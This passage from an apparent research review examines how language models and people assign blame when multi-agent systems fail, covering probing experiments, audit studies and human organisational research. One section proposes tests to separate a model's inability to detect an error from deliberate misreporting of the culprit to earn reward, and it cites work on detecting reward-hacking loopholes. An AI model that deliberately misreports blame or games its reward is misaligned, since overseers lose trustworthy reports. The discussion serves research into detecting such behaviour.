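| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
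| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30 | 13 | 46 | 0 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 found the step in only one more long log than Opus 5. Canale and Soulis tested newer models, but they scored repairs, so the results aren't comparable.

The probing experiment used seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each step in a log, the researchers recorded the activations at the step's last token, at two places in every layer. They trained a linear classifier, the probe, to separate the labeled steps from the others. On a new log, the probe's answer was the step with the highest score. It found the labeled step more often than the best of three prompting methods for every model, on both short and long logs. With Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the probe found the labeled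 step in 28.6% of the long logs, compared with 7.1% for the best prompting method.

*Grafting* tries to bring this information into the answer. It works on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text:

1. Using labeled training logs, find up to five "locator" heads whose attention most often falls on the labeled step as the model is about to answer.
2. Find up to five "writer" heads that contribute most to the step number the model gives, whether or not that number is right.
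3. On a new log, let the locator heads vote for a step. Then adjust the writer heads' activity to make that step's number more likely as the answer.

Grafting found the labeled step more often than the best prompting method in all 14 comparisons, but it named the right agent less often in three of them. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the long logs, agent accuracy fell from 64% to 32%.

The gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's answers doesn't show intent, and the probe may have learned cues from its labels. When prompted, none of the seven small models found the labeled step in short logs more than 24% of the time. Always naming the second step would do slightly better, at 26% on the full set of these logs, so a probe could gain a lot just by learning where the labels tend to fall. The probe probably learned more than that, since its scores on short logs ranged from 37% to 48%, but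 the study doesn't compare it with a position-only rule. The study also doesn't explain how the researchers chose which layer to report. If they chose the best layer using the test logs, the scores would be too high.

Grafting doesn't resolve this, because it uses labels to choose the locator heads, even though it needs none for a new log. A head that usually attends to the second step could be chosen, and grafting would then write that position into the answer.

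The gap can also reverse, as it did on natural failures in Xu and Gao's audit. Small models may have trouble with the answer format. A model could react internally to a faulty passage and still fail to give that passage's step number in a 29-step log.

### Telling ignorance, shortcuts and misreporting apart

Suppose a trained model blames the retriever for an error that the coder made. It may be unable to detect the coder's error, it may be following a shortcut, or it may be naming the retriever because it expects that answer to earn more. Three tests would help to separate these explanations:

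| Test | Cannot detect the error | Learned shortcut | Deliberate misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move or remove the suspected cue | No consistent change | The blame changes | Little change |
| Apply a probe fitted before the blame training | Doesn't pick out the coder | May or may not pick out the coder | Picks out the coder |
| Change which answer the model believes the grader rewards | Little change in accuracy | Little change | The blame follows the reward |

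The probe needs the same precaution as in the puzzle experiment. Researchers would have to fit it on pairs of logs that differ only in which agent made the mistake, so that position and style couldn't predict the answer. Even then, a positive result wouldn't show whether the misreporting was deliberate or a rewarded habit, because a model that bluffs out of habit may also keep information about the truth.

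Changing a model's beliefs about its grader could show whether it misreports the culprit or fails to detect it. Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training two copies of the model on different documents. The first copy's documents would describe a grader that favors blaming the retriever and developers who want the true culprit named. The second copy's documents would describe a grader that wants the true culprit named and developers who favor blaming the retriever. If the first copy blamed the retriever and the second correctly named the coder on the same logs, the model could evidently find the culprit, and whether it named the culprit depended on what it believed would be rewarded. To show that training the model to assign blame caused this, researchers would have to repeat the test on the model from before that training and find a smaller effect.

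A negative result would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable measurements, and their models didn't always recall the new beliefs in complex tasks. A blame-assigner reading a long log might also fail to recall what it learned from the documents.

Needing little reasoning can also suggest that a model is taking a shortcut. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduces TRACE, a score that is higher when a model can reach a rewarded answer with less reasoning. The score rose sharply when a model began to exploit a loophole and fell during the training of a model that didn't. In failure attribution, a high score on one log would be weak evidence of a shortcut, because an obvious crash also takes little reasoning to diagnose. A rise during training on logs that require comparing distant steps would be more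 suspicious.

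## Controlled experiments on how language models assign blame

A general language model may tend to blame certain components before any training on failure logs, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen that tendency. The experiments below tested models not trained to assign blame. They show which components might be convenient targets from the start, but none of them can show scapegoating as defined here.

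In some of these experiments, the researchers inserted the fault themselves, so they could tell when the model blamed the wrong component. In others, nobody knew which component was at fault, so the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the judge's role, and checked whether the verdict changed. This method can show that a model's verdicts are inconsistent, but not which verdict is wrong.

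### A supply chain with known defects

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain with six links: raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distributor intake, and shop intake. A separate agent handles each link and files a report. If an agent notices a problem, it also reports where the problem seems to have started.

Each defective run contains one defect, either a missing record or a quantity that contradicts earlier figures. The defect enters at one of the first five links, and each link is the source in 96 of the 480 base cases, a fault share of 20%. The agents never see one another's reports, so one agent's mistaken theory can't influence the next. One version of the chain uses GPT-4.1 Mini for every agent, and the other uses Claude Haiku 4.5.

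When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini named the first link in 95% of cases, wherever the defect had entered. Measured against the known source, this is a large bias. Arslan also measured how much information the accusations carried about the real source. Identifying one of five equally likely links takes about 2.3 bits. GPT-4.1 Mini's accusations in these cases carried 0.046 bits, and Claude Haiku 4.5's carried 0.715.

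GPT-4.1 Mini usually blamed the first link, even when the missing document belonged to another role. The program chose the missing document at random, so it was easy to check whether blame followed the document's role. The model blamed the first link for 96% of missing material certificates, which would make sense because that link certifies materials. But it also blamed that link for 97% of missing quality-control sign-offs and 88% of missing final release checks.

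Agents also appeared to protect their own company, but their position in the chain explained this. When a different company owned each link, GPT-4.1 Mini's agents identified the source in 37.2% of cases in which another company was at fault, but in only 6.1% of cases in which their own was. However, the agent at the defective link finds the defect in its incoming material, so it has reason to suspect someone upstream. Arslan therefore looked at chains in which one company owned all six links, leaving no other company to blame. Among agents one link after the defect, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the defect had entered. At matching positions, accuracy was much the same whether one company or three owned the chain.

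Neither explanation accounts for the preference for the first link. That preference can't be a sensible default guess either, since every link was equally likely to be the source.

### How one line in a report misled the auditor

A separate model, Qwen3-30B, acted as the auditor. It read the six reports and named the source of the defect. In 95% of runs, it chose a link that at least one agent had suggested.

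In about 60% of the runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents, no agent had suggested the true source. The auditor found it in only 4.1% of these runs, although a random guess among the five links would be right 20% of the time. When the same auditor read the raw documents from these runs instead of the reports, it found the source 60.3% of the time.

Arslan then deleted one line from the reports, the one that named the suspected source, and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how often the auditor found the true source:

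| Agents | Was the true source among their suggestions? | Suspect named | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

The reports therefore contained useful evidence that the auditor neglected when they also named a suspect. They had still lost some information, since accuracy remained below the 60.3% achieved with the raw documents. The auditor's abstentions fell from 34.8% to 26.2%, so it didn't improve by declining to answer in hard cases. The results were nearly the same when Arslan repeated the comparison with both kinds of report shuffled together.

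Deleting the line has a cost, because the agents' suspicions are sometimes right. If a fraction w of runs has no correct suggestion, the figures for GPT-4.1 Mini imply that deletion changes accuracy by

41.2w − 14.7(1 − w) points.

This is positive when w is above about 26%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the break-even point is about 25%, and the actual fraction was 27%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, so overall accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 63.5%.

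More capable auditors made the same mistake. When GPT-4.1 Mini's suggestions were all wrong, GPT-5 found the source in 5.0% of runs with the line and 28.1% without it. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% with the line and 52.5% without it. In a simulated software-delivery pipeline, deleting the line raised the original auditor's accuracy from 6.8% to 54.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini agents, and from 11.5% to 72.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Deleting it caused no clear loss in that pipeline when the agents' suggestions were right.

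Ordinary agent logs can contain similar remarks. In the census system, the checker might write that the coder's result looks doubtful. A blame-assigner could learn to repeat such suspicions, which would be rewarded whenever they were correct. The component that other agents complain about most often would then be convenient to blame.

### False alarms and shared responsibility

Arslan also ran the chain without a defect and told the auditor that there might be nothing to find. The auditor never accused anyone in the 7,996 runs where no agent reported a problem. When at least one agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. The second figure comes from only 281 runs, but it is higher than the 40.4% of runs with a defect in which the auditor named anyone. Whether the auditor accused anyone therefore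 depended heavily on whether an agent had complained.

The wording of the task also mattered. When an earlier prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, the auditor agreed in 62.3% of the clean, silent runs for one kind of agent and 83.3% for the other. Arslan doesn't count these answers as invented accusations, because the prompt's claim was false. A blame-assigner faces similar pressure when the task itself was defective and the prompt asks only which agent was responsible.

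The study's original purpose was to test whether shared responsibility makes agents less likely to report problems. Some agents read that flagging anomalies was their individual duty, and others read that it was a collective duty. Before collecting the data, Arslan predicted that the gap between the two groups would widen as more companies shared the chain, but it didn't. The estimated changes in the gap were +1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and both could be due to chance.

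A later, exploratory analysis found that individually responsible agents were slightly better at telling defective runs from clean ones, by 3.8 and 5.9 points, and that this gap stayed the same regardless of the number of companies. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the improvement was clear only with the most emphatic of three wordings.

### A harmless oddity that attracts blame

In the supply chain, the misleading evidence came from other agents' suspicions. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmless oddity in the log can have a similar effect. In one of the test systems, a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, the researchers gave one agent a fault in each run. For example, the News Analyst might invent a corporate scandal, or the Risk Manager might ignore the other agents' advice to reduce risk. A single judge then read the whole log and marked which of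 15 components had caused the failure.

The judge often blamed the Fundamentals Analyst, which reports on companies' finances. In the 85 runs per judge model where another component was at fault, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash blamed the Fundamentals Analyst 42 times, GPT-OSS 120B 68 times and GPT-OSS 20B 36 times. GPT-OSS 120B gave almost the same answer in every run, whichever fault the researchers had inserted.

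The likely reason is an error in the analyst's data feed, which includes financial results dated after the simulated day. The error was unrelated to the inserted faults, but the researchers left it in because real systems contain such oddities. They also suggest that the logs were too long for the judge to handle, so it gave a default answer. Rerunning the test with a corrected feed would help separate these explanations, but they haven't done so.

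Because the researchers had inserted the faults and knew the true causes, this result also shows that the blame was biased relative to those causes. The analyst is a good example of a convenient component because it had a visible flaw that hadn't caused the failure.

In the other test system, a simulated clinic for children with cerebral palsy, the error was the opposite of GPT-4.1 Mini's. A doctor agent makes the first assessment, and other agents choose and supervise the treatment. In the 60 runs per model that included a fault by the doctor, the judge identified the exact set of faulty components only twice, once or never, depending on the model. It usually blamed a later component or reported no fault. Untrained models therefore don't all tend to blame whichever component acts first.

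### Asking the agents themselves

POIROT is mainly a method for having the agents investigate their own failure. In the most successful version, each agent privately reviews the part of the log it took part in, assesses its own work and that of the others, and votes on which components were at fault. A program then counts the votes. The researchers also tried showing the agents one another's assessments before they voted. These are the results for the trading firm:

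| Model | Single judge | Private votes | Votes after sharing assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 85% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33% | 83% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40% | 67% | 54% |

Private voting also beat the single judge with all three models on the clinic and on Who&When, although one of the nine differences could be due to chance.

Sharing the assessments lowered accuracy because most of them mentioned the odd data feed. Many agents kept their own suspect but added the component that the others had mentioned. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes gained an innocent component. A vote for both the culprit and the Fundamentals Analyst is partly right, but if most agents vote this way, the analyst can receive at least as many votes as the culprit. Sharing made little difference to accuracy on the clinic and Who&When, where no innocent component stood out as much.

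The researchers also let the agents question one another after sharing their assessments. This reduced agreement on the wrong component, but accuracy in the trading firm was still 17 to 35 points lower than with private votes. In the clinic, accuracy was 13 to 16 points lower than when the agents voted right after reading the assessments.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single judge, because the program that counts the votes marks exactly as many components as were at fault, while the judge has to work out that number. DeepSeek's agents scored 83% on the trading firm when they voted without reviewing their own work, so most of DeepSeek's improvement came from having twelve readers and counting their votes rather than from self-examination. Private voting also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single judge in the two systems for which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report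 full token counts.

One fault in the clinic comes from a human, a parent who presses for more treatment sessions than the protocol allows. When only the parent was at fault, GPT-OSS 120B identified the parent in 9 of 10 runs when it acted as the outside judge. Agents running on the same model did so in 5 of 10 runs when they voted privately, and in 2 of 10 after questioning one another. Whether the model blames a person can therefore depend on its position in the system and what it has read.

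### Verdicts that change with the judge's role

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether language models show what psychologists call *actor-observer asymmetry*, a tendency to explain one's own failures by circumstances and other people's by their faults. They varied the judge's role while keeping the evidence the same. For the test, they had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of ambiguous failures. In one, a request times out, which could mean that the server was slow or that the agent had set too short a limit. Half the records involve a user and an agent, and half involve an agent that plans the work and another that carries it out.

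Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. Both times it had to choose between a fault in the agent and an external cause. Each half of the set contains 100 records:

| Model | User and agent: blamed the agent in both roles | User and agent: verdict changed | Two agents: verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 6 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 72 | 23 | 33 |
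| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 18 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83 | 15 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | 74 | 21 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51 | 33 | 32 |

Most changes in verdict matched the human pattern. With the user records, GPT-5 blamed the agent in 73 cases when it was playing that agent and in 94 when it was the auditor. In 22 cases it blamed the agent only as the auditor, and in one case only when playing the agent. Random inconsistency would have produced roughly equal numbers of each.

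GPT-5.1 was the most consistent model on the user records because it almost always blamed the agent. It blamed the agent in both roles in 94 cases and never blamed the user in both. A model trained to please users might learn to avoid blaming them, but this experiment can't show that GPT-5.1 did. The researchers meant the records to have no correct answer, and the model couldn't choose shared fault. GPT-5.1 also wrote the records, so it may have made the agents look more at fault than intended. In the records with two agents, its consistent verdicts were more balanced, with 42 against the agent and 32 for an external cause.

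Li and colleagues also tested role-dependent blame on tasks where the cause of failure is known. In these tasks, a model answers questions about financial reports or databases using evidence from an earlier retrieval step. A wrong answer counts as an external failure if essential evidence was missing, and as the answering model's mistake if the evidence was sufficient. Three open models changed their diagnosis when the role changed in 18% to 53% of cases.

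A model can give the same diagnosis whatever its role and still be wrong. On the database task, QwQ-32B changed its answer in 27% of cases, but its accuracy was only 35%, so most of its errors must have come in cases where its role made no difference. ReTAS, the researchers' training method, aims to remove the effect of the role, but this would not correct those errors unless the model also became better at diagnosis.

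Verdicts can also change with the identity of the people involved. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tested four models on accounts of personal disputes. Making the other party a woman raised the odds that a model would blame the narrator by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model. The models were lenient overall, so a large increase in the odds could still mean only a modest increase in guilty verdicts. These disputes have no known culprit either, so the result shows that the models were inconsistent but not which version of a story they judged correctly.

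### Seeing what happened next

A judge's verdict can also depend on how much of the run it sees. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, tested this on an agent that searches a program's code for the files related to a reported bug. They asked a judge to find the step most to blame, and varied whether it could see the steps that came after the one it was assessing. The judging model and its instructions stayed the same.

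Showing the judging model the later steps moved the blame to a later step in 59 of 70 runs and left it unchanged in 10. The average shift was 54% of the run's length, or about 11 steps in a 20-step run. Two other judging models showed the same effect on a set of 23 runs.

When the judge could see the whole run, 90% of the steps it chose used or revealed one of the files the agent was supposed to find, compared with 41% of all steps. Among these relevant steps, the judge favored late ones. It was therefore responding to the content of the log as well as to position. A rule that always named the last step matched the judge's choice in only 17% of runs.

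He and colleagues regard the shift as a bias. Later steps partly result from the step being judged, so considering them can distort an estimate of how much that step mattered. The effect resembles hindsight bias in people. But later steps can also be legitimate evidence. For example, an agent's search may look sensible until the next page of results shows that it misspelled a function's name. A judge that can't see those results might miss the mistake and blame something earlier.

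To decide which verdicts were better, we would need to know the true effect of each step. The researchers tried to measure this by restarting the agent from 190 points in 38 tasks, but after correcting for the number of tests, they could not confirm an effect for any individual step. The experiment therefore shows that the verdict depends on what the judge can see, but not that the later verdicts are wrong. There is some reason to suspect late verdicts, because Shen and colleagues found late labels on steps where the agent already had little chance of recovering.

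### Credit and blame in pairs

In these experiments, models mostly had to name one or more culprits. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead let models divide responsibility with a partner. They paired 800 agents for a game that 764 people had already played. All the agents used Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions that made some cautious and others bold.

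Each player chooses one of nine locations. Locations farther out offer a larger reward but carry a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair goes to the midpoint of the two choices and shares the result. Each player then rates their own share of the credit or blame on a five-point scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own).

On average, people claimed 0.081 more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. For the agents, the difference was 0.031. The partner who shifted blame was also different:

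| Player's choice | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than the partner's | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Riskier than the partner's | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |

Among people, the safer player took much less of the blame than of the credit. This could be reasonable, since that player's choice had reduced the risk. Among the agents, the riskier player took less of the blame, although that player's choice had made an attack more likely. The agents' smaller average difference therefore doesn't mean they divided blame more fairly.

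The game doesn't define each player's true share of responsibility, so neither pattern can be called an error. The result also comes from a single model. Still, the agents split blame evenly in 74% of rounds, which suggests that letting a model divide blame won't necessarily make it weigh the evidence.

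## Research on blame in human organisations

People also blame whoever is convenient, and economists, psychologists and accident investigators have studied the reasons for decades. Some reasons, such as protecting a reputation, depend on motives that a model may not have. Others depend on what the records contain or which repairs are cheap, and could affect a model in training much as they affect an investigator. Human verdicts can also shape a model directly if developers use them as training labels.

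### Punishing whoever made the final choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can avoid punishment for an unfair decision by letting someone else make it. Students in Zurich played in groups of four: a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers. The dictator could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and the delegate and 1 for each receiver. The dictator could also pass the choice to the delegate, who couldn't refuse it. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. In another version, the dictator could pass the choice to a computerized die with a 40% chance of an unfair result. These are the average numbers of points that receivers took away after an unfair division:

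| Who made the unfair choice | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators took advantage of this. When receivers could punish, 56% of 36 dictators delegated the choice, compared with 17% of 35 when receivers couldn't. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers did not punish delegating dictators more as they gained experience.

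The receivers' leniency may have been partly justified. Bartling and Fischbacher measure responsibility by how much each player raised the chance of an unfair result. If that chance was p before anyone acted and q after the dictator delegated, and the delegate then chose unfairly, the shares are

dictator: (q − p) / (1 − p); delegate: (1 − q) / (1 − p).

Participants in a separate session expected 34% of delegates to choose unfairly. The overall chance of an unfair result was already about 33%, so delegating barely changed it. A measure of responsibility based on how much each player's choice raised that chance therefore assigns 2% to the dictator and 98% to the delegate. Shen and colleagues used a similar calculation to divide responsibility among the steps of a failed run. The measure also predicted punishment better than measures based only on outcomes or intentions. However, a quarter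 of the points that receivers took from the two players came from the dictator, so receivers held dictators more responsible than the measure implies.

This defense doesn't work for the experiment in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013), where delegating ruled out a fair result because the intermediary could choose only between two unfair ones. Dictators who delegated still received less punishment than those who chose an unfair result themselves, and they earned more. The intermediary received more punishment than when the dictator chose directly. This didn't happen when the intermediary merely started a random draw, so the act of choosing apparently attracted the blame, even though neither option was fair.

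Similarly, suppose the planner in the census system tells the retriever to use one of two outdated websites. The retriever picks one, and the log shows that this choice led to the wrong figure. An annotator with the same tendency as these receivers would blame the retriever, even though the planner had made the right answer impossible.

Using a go-between does not always deflect blame. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson, rather than the decision maker, announced an unfair decision. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the message.

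### Blaming people for bad luck

Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, studied blame for events that the person blamed could not influence. They recruited 554 economics students and paired each "agent" with a "principal". In every round, the agent chose either a fixed payment or a lottery for the principal. One round offered $9 for certain or a 25% chance of $30. Everyone watched the die roll that decided the lottery, even if the agent had chosen the fixed payment. The principal then divided up to $15 of the experimenters' money between that agent and another agent picked at random.

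When the agent had chosen the fixed payment, the lottery had no effect on the principal's earnings. Principals nevertheless paid the agent $1.67 less if the lottery would have won. They paid the other agent more in the same situation, so a worse mood doesn't explain the reduction. The effect fell to $1.07 when each dollar principals gave cost them 33 cents of their own money, and to $0.79 when it cost them a dollar.

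Bad luck distorted the principals' judgment of the decision, but they still considered whether the choice had been sensible. In the main experiment, they paid about 49 cents more for every extra dollar that the chosen option was worth on average.

Earlier experiments had found a similar pattern in opinions. In the studies by Baron and Hershey (1988) that Gurdal and colleagues discuss, people read about a decision whose result depended on chance, and they judged the decision more favorably after a good result. This *outcome bias* can make a decision look worse after a bad result even when everybody agrees on the odds. The related *hindsight bias*, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975, affects estimates of the odds themselves. People who know how an event ended think that ending was more predictable than people who don't know think it was, so a mistake can look easier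 to foresee.

Annotators who label failed runs are exposed to both biases because they know every run ended badly. The definition of the decisive error can have the same effect if the "correct" action is whichever one turns out best. Under that definition, an agent who sensibly takes $9 over a 25% chance of $30 has made an error whenever the lottery would have won. Similarly, using replay in the census system could lead to the retriever being blamed for trusting an official source that contained a misprint.

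### Punishing someone known to be innocent

The receivers and principals in these games could at least point to a choice that the accused had made. *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2023) examined the punishment of people who had made no such choice. Its main sample was 337 students from the Slovak majority in eastern Slovakia, where the Roma are a disadvantaged minority.

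Each student learned about three strangers who had earned 8 euros each. The first could destroy some or all of the second's earnings without gaining anything. The third did nothing. The student then decided whether to reduce the third person's earnings, at a cost of 10 cents per euro. Photographs showed whether this bystander came from the majority or the Roma minority, and the victim always came from the student's own group.

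When the wrongdoer did no harm, students took almost nothing from bystanders of either group. For each additional euro of harm, they took 0.08 euros more from a majority bystander and 0.16 euros more from a Roma one. The difference remained when the wrongdoer came from the majority, so students weren't punishing the Roma collectively for what one of them had done. 23% of the students punished a bystander at least once. They responded to harm about five times more strongly in a separate task that let them punish the wrongdoer.

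Bauer and colleagues also tested 484 Roma participants, who punished bystanders too but did not treat majority bystanders clearly worse than Roma ones. The difference between the two samples fell just short of statistical significance. The study can't separate ethnicity from social status, because the two are correlated in the region.

Students knew the bystander was innocent, so they were not mistaken about who was at fault. Bauer and colleagues suggest that witnessing an injustice may weaken self-control or make harmful behavior feel more acceptable, and that some students may have resented a Roma worker earning more than the victim. All three explanations rely on motives or feelings that a blame-assigning model need not have. But the experiment shows that a bias can be absent in normal conditions and appear only after something has gone wrong, which is when people write failure labels.

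### Drivers and their automated cars

When a person and a machine both make mistakes, people may blame the person more. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, described invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and a second could step in. In the main comparison, one driver was human and the other was a machine. The first failed to avoid the pedestrian, and the second failed to intervene. Participants rated each on a scale from 0 to 100:

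| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1: short description | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2: short description | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3: choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4: realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5: newspaper article, national US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

Participants tended to blame the human more in every study, but the effect was small in the largest and most representative one. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, making a mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points. The preference for blaming humans therefore mattered mainly when the facts did not single out one driver, just as a default guess matters mainly when a log is unclear.

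The machine also received less blame when a human filled the other role. In the first study, the machine's rating averaged 68 when machines filled both roles, 57 when a human was its backup, and 53 when it was the backup to a human. Part of this drop may be reasonable, because the manufacturer is responsible for two mistakes instead of one when machines fill both roles.

IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* describes research at TU Delft in which drivers of partly automated cars received most of the blame even for crashes they could not reasonably have prevented. Language models don't necessarily share this tendency. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.1 almost always blamed the AI agent instead of the human user.

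### The operator closest to the accident

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar pattern in real accidents. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who is blamed for a failure despite having had little control over the automated system involved. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

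One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979:

1. Two days before the accident, workers tested some valves and left them closed, which disabled pipes that should have supplied emergency cooling water. No indicator in the control room showed this.
2. At 4 a.m. on March 28, two workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away. The reactor shut down automatically, as its designers had intended.
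3. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then jammed, and cooling water drained out.
4. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full.
5. Believing that there was too much water, they turned off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

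Within two weeks of the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed it mainly to human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that blaming them leaves out the design of the control room and the managers who had saved money on valve tests and ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

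The decisive-error rule would not necessarily blame the operators either. Leaving the pumps on might have prevented the meltdown, but so might an earlier correction, such as closing the jammed valve, and the rule picks the earliest correction that would have worked. The result also depends on where the record begins. A log that started with the first alarm would leave out the valve test, and even a log of the whole week would not include the design of the control room. Similarly, the log of a multi-agent run shows what the checker did but not the developer's decision about which information the checker would receive, so a model that can only name a step in the log cannot name that decision.

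Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, describes another way to exclude a cause. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The manufacturer knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that this left the pilots as the only part of the system that could officially have failed. Labels that omit outside services similarly leave only the remaining components to blame.

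These case studies show how the operator can come to take the blame, but not how often. Elish also gives a counterexample in which news reports blamed the computer: the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that misplaced blame is more likely just after a widely publicized accident, before anyone has investigated it thoroughly.

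The first fatal crash between a self-driving car and a pedestrian fits this suggestion. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the car's safety operator might face charges. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took until 2019 to complete its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, the car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Elish adds that the car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking.

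The NTSB's independent investigation gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a cell phone throughout the trip. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against overreliance on the automation, all of which it traced to the company's safety culture. The other factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight. If a training set recorded only one culprit per incident, it would list the operator and omit the other factors.

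### Investigations that find what they look for

Investigators may overlook causes even when they have time and independence. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, compared eight accident investigation manuals. Every manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, generally people, technology, organisation and information. Investigations found causes that reflected these assumptions, and those causes became the problems to fix. The study examined the manuals' instructions, so it doesn't measure how many causes real investigators missed.

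Patient Safety Learning's *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) summarizes a follow-up study that interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators about their work in practice. The investigators described many influences that led them away from simply finding causes and fixing them. Many investigations stopped at causes for which a remedy was already available. This gives even honest investigators an incentive to blame whatever is easy to change. For example, after a nurse gives the wrong drug, a hospital can retrain the nurse within a week, but replacing two drug packages that look alike may require a new supplier. An inquiry that has to recommend something achievable may therefore stop at the nurse's error.

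A blame-assigning model could learn both habits. The allowed answers and the labeling instructions serve the same purpose as the investigator's manual. If developers reward only diagnoses that lead to a repair they can carry out, the model gets no reward for naming a cause they cannot fix. This is true even if the reward does not favor easy repairs. For example, if a training system automatically tests repairs to agents' prompts but cannot test changes to an outside service, it can only confirm diagnoses that blame a prompt.

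### Reporting without blame

People who expect punishment for admitting mistakes may leave them out of the record. Blame-free reporting is meant to prevent this by protecting those who report. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, accepts confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, but not for accidents or crimes.

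Fear of punishment can bias training data drawn from error reports, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital's nurses and pharmacists each cause 50 dosing errors as a group, and the nurses file all the reports. They report 40 of the pharmacists' errors but, fearing punishment, only 10 of their own. Pharmacists then appear in 80% of the reports, although they caused half of the errors. If the nurses were protected from punishment and reported 40 of their own errors too, each group would appear in half of the reports. Every report is true in both cases, so checking individual reports would not reveal the bias. A rise in reports also doesn't prove that a hospital has become safer, because it could reflect greater honesty, more mistakes or both.

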